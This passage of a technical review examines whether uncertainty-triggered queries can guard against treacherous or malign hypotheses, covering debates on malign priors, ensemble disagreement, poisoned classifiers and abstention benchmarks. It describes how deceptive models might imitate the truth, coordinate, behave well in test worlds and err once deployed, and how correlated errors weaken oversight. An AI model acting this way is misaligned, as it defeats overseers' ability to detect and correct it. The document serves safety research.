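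Cohen answered that the disagreement itself triggers the query, so the imitator doesn't decide in advance which moments to guard. While the truth is in the top set, a dangerous model is exposed whenever it errs. It can only give up or wait in case the operators lose patience and raise the threshold α, which would push the truth out of the top set.

Cohen and Christiano disagree partly about the query budget. Cohen's answer works if the learner can always ask, while Christiano's argument applies once the number of queries has a fixed limit. In the same discussion, Cohen said he was thinking about the share of rounds in which people would tolerate a query over the long run, not the total number of queries.

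Hubinger suspected that treacherous models would coordinate. Cohen replied that the models can't interact, and that any model that refused to cooperate would still benefit if the others cooperated. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that the models might share some goals, so one would make a sacrifice to let another take control. Cohen thought that few models would have such goals. In the worst kind of coordination, all the treacherous models would imitate the true model until it left the top set, and then err together. Cohen's theorem rules this out if α is small enough, because the true model then almost certainly never leaves the top set.

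These arguments about incentives are informal, and they apply only to hypotheses that contain strategic agents. A program can also be hard-coded to err in a particular round, such as round 7,304,112. If malign programs are 100 bits shorter than the truth, hard-coded variants exist for every round and can outweigh the truth, whether or not an agent would choose that round.

Cohen also argued that early data would remove rivals quickly, and that this rapid phase could continue as long as a constant fraction of the treacherous models made errors at the same time. Christiano doubted that competent models would do so, and thought the rapid phase had to end if there were any treacherous models at all. Kosoy's formula already includes the benefit of early data, since its logarithmic term accounts for removing harmless rivals. Early data can't reduce the ε/δ term if the malign hypotheses have so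 far predicted as well as the true one.

### Later work on malign priors

Christiano had argued before 2021 that the Solomonoff prior is malign, and most later work discusses that claim. It concerns the same ratio, but mainly for predictors whose hypotheses include whole simulated universes.

Cohen argues in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that malign programs don't make up most of this prior. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe which features of their world the program outputs, so they can't deliberately control its predictions. A false prediction would also give the program's users a reason to stop running it, which would end that universe. Christiano replied that a long-lived civilization could send signals through many possible outputs at once. He expected far more output rules to pick up such signals than to read one particular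 camera. Both arguments depend on counting output rules, but neither author counted them.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so the beings inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone who does. This doesn't rule out an attack on a learner that approximates the prior, as any learner we could build would have to.

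Cole Wyeth compares description lengths most directly in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), which quotes a calculation by Wei Dai. In this calculation, the true world and the simulators' world have the same laws of physics. The description of each hypothesis then includes those laws, the starting conditions of its world, and a pointer to where the data come from. The simulators' intelligence and technology add nothing to the length because they evolve from the starting conditions. The two lengths could therefore be nearly equal.

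Wyeth is unsure which hypothesis is shorter, but thinks the honest one can't be much longer. The simulators' world must also meet several demanding conditions: it must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Even then, Wyeth thinks the malign hypothesis would not start with a drastic advantage over its rivals and would lose weight over time. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. If the two hypotheses were nearly equal in length, Kosoy's algorithm might need few queries, but a 30-bit difference would mean a billion.

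A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that a computable version of the prior, limited to programs of a certain length and running time, has a finite bound on its total error. Another replied that a malign program can stay well within such a bound and choose when to make its rare errors.

David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) that replacing the Solomonoff prior wouldn't remove the problem. In Matolcsi's argument, an honest and very capable predictor reasons that simulations of its situation probably outnumber the real one, so it changes its prediction to match what the simulators would show it. Matolcsi doesn't estimate how probable such hypotheses are, and thinks none of this will matter in practice for some time.

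The ratio also depends on the programming language that defines the prior. A different language can change each program's length by up to a constant. If it made the honest program 50 bits longer and the malign ones 50 bits shorter, it would multiply the ratio by 2¹⁰⁰, so the constant matters here even though theorists often ignore it. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that no prior is truly universal, because each one expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification. A designer therefore can't determine ε/δ by appealing to simplicity in general.

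None of these works estimates ε/δ for a model of a person. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists no major post newer than Wyeth's. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues depends on a related assumption, that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce.

The closest measurement for networks comes from Scherlis and Belrose, who found that a poisoned image classifier occupied a smaller region of weight space than a normally trained one. That supports Cohen's view that a deviation takes extra bits. But the poisoned network learned its wrong answers from examples its trainers chose. A malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes would derive its errors from a goal with a short description, so it might need far fewer bits.

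## Can a trained network supply the disagreement these algorithms need?

Kosoy's vote, Cohen and colleagues' imitator and SAGE all decide when to query by comparing many hypotheses that fit the data. Ordinary training produces only one network, so engineers usually train a few more or perturb the one they have. The resulting networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but they can all agree on an input where the full hypothesis class is split, and the learner may then make a mistake without querying.

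### One network in place of a version space

In the discussion under michaelcohen's 2021 post, Hubinger objected to applying the imitation theorem to deep learning. The imitator keeps many models and acts alone only as far as they agree, so disagreement from the true model is enough to stop it. Gradient descent is a local search that improves one setting of the weights step by step. Hubinger compared its result to the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, and saw no easy way to make such a search return the top N hypotheses. If the network it finds is treacherous, having the true model in the class doesn't help, because the system doesn't use the true model's predictions.

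Christiano also objected to the amount of computation required. He expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, whereas Kosoy's vote could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ, the ratio of the prior weight on malign hypotheses to the prior weight on the true one.

One of several ways Kosoy suggested to recover more hypotheses is to train the network repeatedly from different random starting weights, or to add noise to gradient descent, and treat the resulting networks as a rough version of the top N hypotheses. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and probably more so as they get larger.

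Another suggestion is to use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes a random network in the limit of infinite width. It gives an exact formula for the uncertainty of each prediction, so a learner could query wherever that uncertainty is high. But a trained network of ordinary width may behave differently from the infinitely wide network the formula describes.

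Kosoy's third proposal is to train a network to abstain. The designer generates many synthetic worlds from a simplicity prior, and the network has to predict what happens in each one or query. A query scores 0. A prediction scores

1 − (1 − a) × max of (p + b)/(q + b),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, the maximum is over all outcomes, and a and b are small constants. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, a perfect prediction scores 0.1, but giving a 50% chance to something impossible scores about −45. The network therefore does best if it predicts only when it is nearly certain. Kosoy said the exact formula was probably not quite right.

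Mistakes in synthetic worlds are harmless, and the designer can count them. Kosoy estimated that testing the network in n such worlds could reduce the chance of failure in deployment to the order of 1/n, provided the real world resembles a draw from the same prior. Hubinger objected that any competitive system will read text from the internet, which would reveal that training is over. A deceptive network could then behave well in every synthetic world and badly afterwards. Kosoy answered that the objection holds only if realizability fails, and the Bayesian theorem assumes realizability too. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty, but doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

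### A unanimous ensemble can be wrong

Suppose a crane's program is a single neuron with two inputs, the load in tonnes and a wind sensor that reads 1 in strong wind and 0 otherwise. It calls a lift safe if this score is positive:

3.5 − load + v × wind.

All the training data come from calm days, so the wind input is always 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so v, the weight on wind, keeps its random starting value. Suppose this value varies across training runs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and every run learns the same rule for the load.

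| Neuron | v | 3 tonnes, calm | 4 tonnes, calm | 1 tonne, windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run 1 | 0.08 | safe | unsafe | safe (score 2.58) |
| Training run 2 | −0.12 | safe | unsafe | safe (score 2.38) |
| Training run 3 | 0.03 | safe | unsafe | safe (score 2.53) |
| Rival that training misses | −3 | safe | unsafe | unsafe (score −0.5) |

The rival fits the calm-day data as well as the other three, so the version space contains conflicting predictions for the windy lift, and a KWIK learner would query. The ensemble's members all agree, so it doesn't query. A training run would disagree only if v started below −2.5, which is 25 standard deviations from the average and happens in fewer than one run in 10^137, so a larger ensemble wouldn't help. The blank pixels in Scherlis and Belrose's digit classifier left weights unconstrained in the same way.

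*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) measures this gap on real data. It compares three ways to find networks that fit a dataset almost as well as the best one: retraining from new random starts, randomly perturbing the trained weights, and an adversarial search that, for each input, pushes the weights towards a different answer. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. On a bank-marketing and a mammography dataset, the retrained networks disagreed on almost no inputs. Random perturbation found many conflicts among networks whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

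The adversarial search found the most conflicts, but it took more than 1,000 times as long as random perturbation. Even its results are underestimates, because no method finds every network that fits. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a larger set of networks that perform nearly equally well doesn't necessarily disagree more, so counting the networks isn't enough to measure their disagreement.

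### How similar are independently trained networks?

Measurements on language models partly support Hubinger's prediction. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines an ensemble's spread as its members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. If all the members agree, the spread is zero. Across 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of small models trained for the study, the spread shrank as models grew. A tenfold increase in size reduced it by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family.

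The error that remained after pooling fell faster, by between 32% and 53% for the same increase in size. Disagreement therefore reveals a growing share of what the models have yet to learn, although the share depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all members share, whatever their size.

Ensembles also disagreed more on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, which is useful for a learner that has to recognize unfamiliar inputs. But this disagreement is averaged over many tokens, so it is weak evidence about any single rare input.

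One might expect models from different companies to be more diverse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

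A learner that queried only when two models gave different answers would miss 60% of the questions that both got wrong, for an average pair of models from HELM. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

Designers can force an ensemble to be more diverse, but its predictions may get worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), encouraging diversity improved 73% of ensembles of small image classifiers but worsened 61% of ensembles of larger ones. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement, the members' predictions spread further apart, but their individual losses rose enough to cancel most of the benefit. These tests measured the quality of the pooled prediction,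 so forced disagreement might still be a useful signal for when to query.

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often split a single training run late, or train small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters) for one finished model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that networks that share a fraction s of their training lose about

0.857 × s^0.445

of the spread that independent runs would have. Splitting halfway loses about 63%. LoRA adapters that branched off 62.5% of the way through had only a half to a quarter of the spread of full networks that branched at the same point. Combined with the formula, this leaves roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of independent runs.

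Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units during prediction and measures how much the output varies, to approximate a Bayesian posterior. *When to ASK* (2026) uses it to decide when a reinforcement-learning agent should consult a language model. Dropout samples only networks close to the trained one, so in the crane example it could set v to zero but never to the rival's −3.

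### Query counts in imitation experiments

The most experience with selective queries comes from imitation learning. The standard method, DAgger, queries the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reaches. Later versions are designed to query less often. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the learner is unsafe, and EnsembleDAgger uses the uncertainty of an ensemble. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger as querying the expert when the members of its ensemble disagree or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

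An error predictor like SafeDAgger's doesn't represent the version space. It learns what past errors looked like, so it may give no warning of a new kind of error. If it was also trained only on calm days, its training would not have taught it to respond to the crane's wind sensor.

Such predictors can still be useful. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a learned uncertainty estimate to robot-control networks and compares it with two other rules for when to ask an expert:

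| Network | Rule for asking | Ask rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | Learned uncertainty | 20.8% | 62.8% |
| MiniVLA | Random, same budget | 20.8% | 54.9% |
| MiniVLA | Entropy of the robot's actions | 34.0% | 58.8% |
| OpenVLA | Learned uncertainty | 33.3% | 68.6% |
| OpenVLA | Random, same budget | 33.3% | 60.3% |
| OpenVLA | Entropy of the robot's actions | 51.6% | 67.3% |

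The learned estimate added about eight percentage points over asking at random, so it identifies some of the moments when help matters. But the robots still failed at more than 30% of tasks.

The designer often sets how frequently a system asks. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier methods require tuning for each task or a hand-picked intervention rate. *When to ASK* likewise chooses its threshold from the uncertainties seen during training. A low query count in such a system partly reflects the designer's choice of threshold, so it is weak evidence about how many queries the problem needs.

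The Cartpole test by Sekhari and colleagues comes closer to the theory. The learner receives four measurements (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Its network has one hidden layer of four units, with about 25 parameters in total.

SAGE's theory requires searching every plausible function. The experiment instead trains a second network to differ as much as possible from the current prediction, with a penalty for departing from past estimates on the queried inputs. To save time, the search starts from the previous round's network weights and stops when progress slows. A penalty weight of 1 mostly led to poor performance, while larger values gave similar results to one another. The main test with one expert used 50.

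Making fewer queries meant that the learner took longer than DAgger to reach the best score. But for the same number of queries, it did better than a learner that asked at every opportunity and received noiseless answers.

The advantage of this method over an ensemble is that it actively searches for a network that disagrees. In the crane example it could find the rival, since the calm-day data place no limit on v. But if the search stops too early, it underestimates the disagreement, and the learner may fail to query. Sekhari and colleagues say that maintaining the exact version space is intractable without strong assumptions. The approximation's success with 25 adjustable numbers is little evidence that it works with billions.

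### Language models that should abstain

Suppose a dog is prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and its owner asks a language model how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or decline to name a dose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack necessary details, while others contain false premises or concern things nobody knows. The benchmark also includes new examples made by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

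The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of unknown facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained at almost the same rate. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models better at answerable problems but reduced their abstention by 24% on average. One of them, s1, became more accurate when it could reason for longer, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

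The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A network can therefore detect an unanswerable question and still rarely abstain, perhaps because training favoured definite answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

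These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's systems. The benchmark also measures something different from KWIK learning, because a learner's hypotheses could all agree that the right reply is to ask for the dog's weight. The results do show that better accuracy doesn't automatically bring better abstention.

### Telling an easy problem from undetected ignorance

The travel-agency imitator could check every model in its class, so its low query count meant that the inputs were easy. A low count from a neural network is harder to interpret. A large network can usually fit all the past answers and still give either output on a new input, so the hypotheses that fit those answers disagree almost everywhere. Any network that rarely queries must be ignoring some of them. That is harmless if the true hypothesis isn't among those ignored, but the query count doesn't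 show whether it is.

A simulation with paired worlds could:

1. Build two worlds that give identical answers on ordinary inputs and opposite answers on one rare kind of input. In one crane world, for example, wind is harmless, and in the other it makes every lift unsafe.
2. Run the same learner in both worlds, with the same random seed and the same sequence of inputs.
3. Record what it does on the first rare input. It has seen identical data in both worlds, so it makes the same move in each. If it predicts, it is wrong in one of them.
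4. Repeat this with many kinds of rare input that the learner's designers did not know about in advance.

The learner should be compared with random querying at the same overall rate. If it queries on 2% of all inputs, random querying would catch about 2% of the rare ones. A learner that catches nearly all of them makes few queries because the ordinary inputs are easy, whereas one that catches only about 2% makes few because it fails to detect its own ignorance. If a learner misses none of 300 independently chosen kinds of rare input, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1% for inputs of that sort. Ruling out a miss rate of one in a million would require a far larger test.

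*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the necessary tools: simulated experts and a range of environments for agents that must decide when to hand over control. The agents train without interacting with the experts, then face new conditions.

Outside a simulation, there is no second world to compare. Kosoy suggested training a second network to make the opposite prediction, then comparing its training time and weight size with the first network's. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses a related method called Detectron to check batches of new inputs. Detectron trains "critic" networks to agree with the original network on its training data but disagree with it on the new batch.

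One test used tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data, where the original classifier was much less accurate. With batches of ten images and a 5% false-alarm rate for both methods, disagreement within an ordinary ensemble revealed the change 10% of the time, while Detectron's critics revealed it 97% of the time. A deliberate search could therefore find disagreement that the ensemble's members mostly did not show. The difference was smaller for a subtler change in everyday photographs, which the ensemble detected 23% of the time and Detectron 37%.

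After enough training, the critics disagree with the original network on almost every input, even those from the original source. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore train other critics on new inputs from that source as a baseline, and check whether disagreement is higher on the batch being tested. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves the critics' training objective, so that they detect changes in a heart-disease dataset more reliably.

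An operator could apply the same comparison to inputs where a learner did not query. If reversing the prediction takes as much training as it does on ordinary inputs with known answers, the decision not to query looks reasonable. If it takes much less, the learner probably should have queried. But the comparison wouldn't detect a malign hypothesis that errs on an ordinary-looking input, because that prediction would be as hard to reverse as any other.
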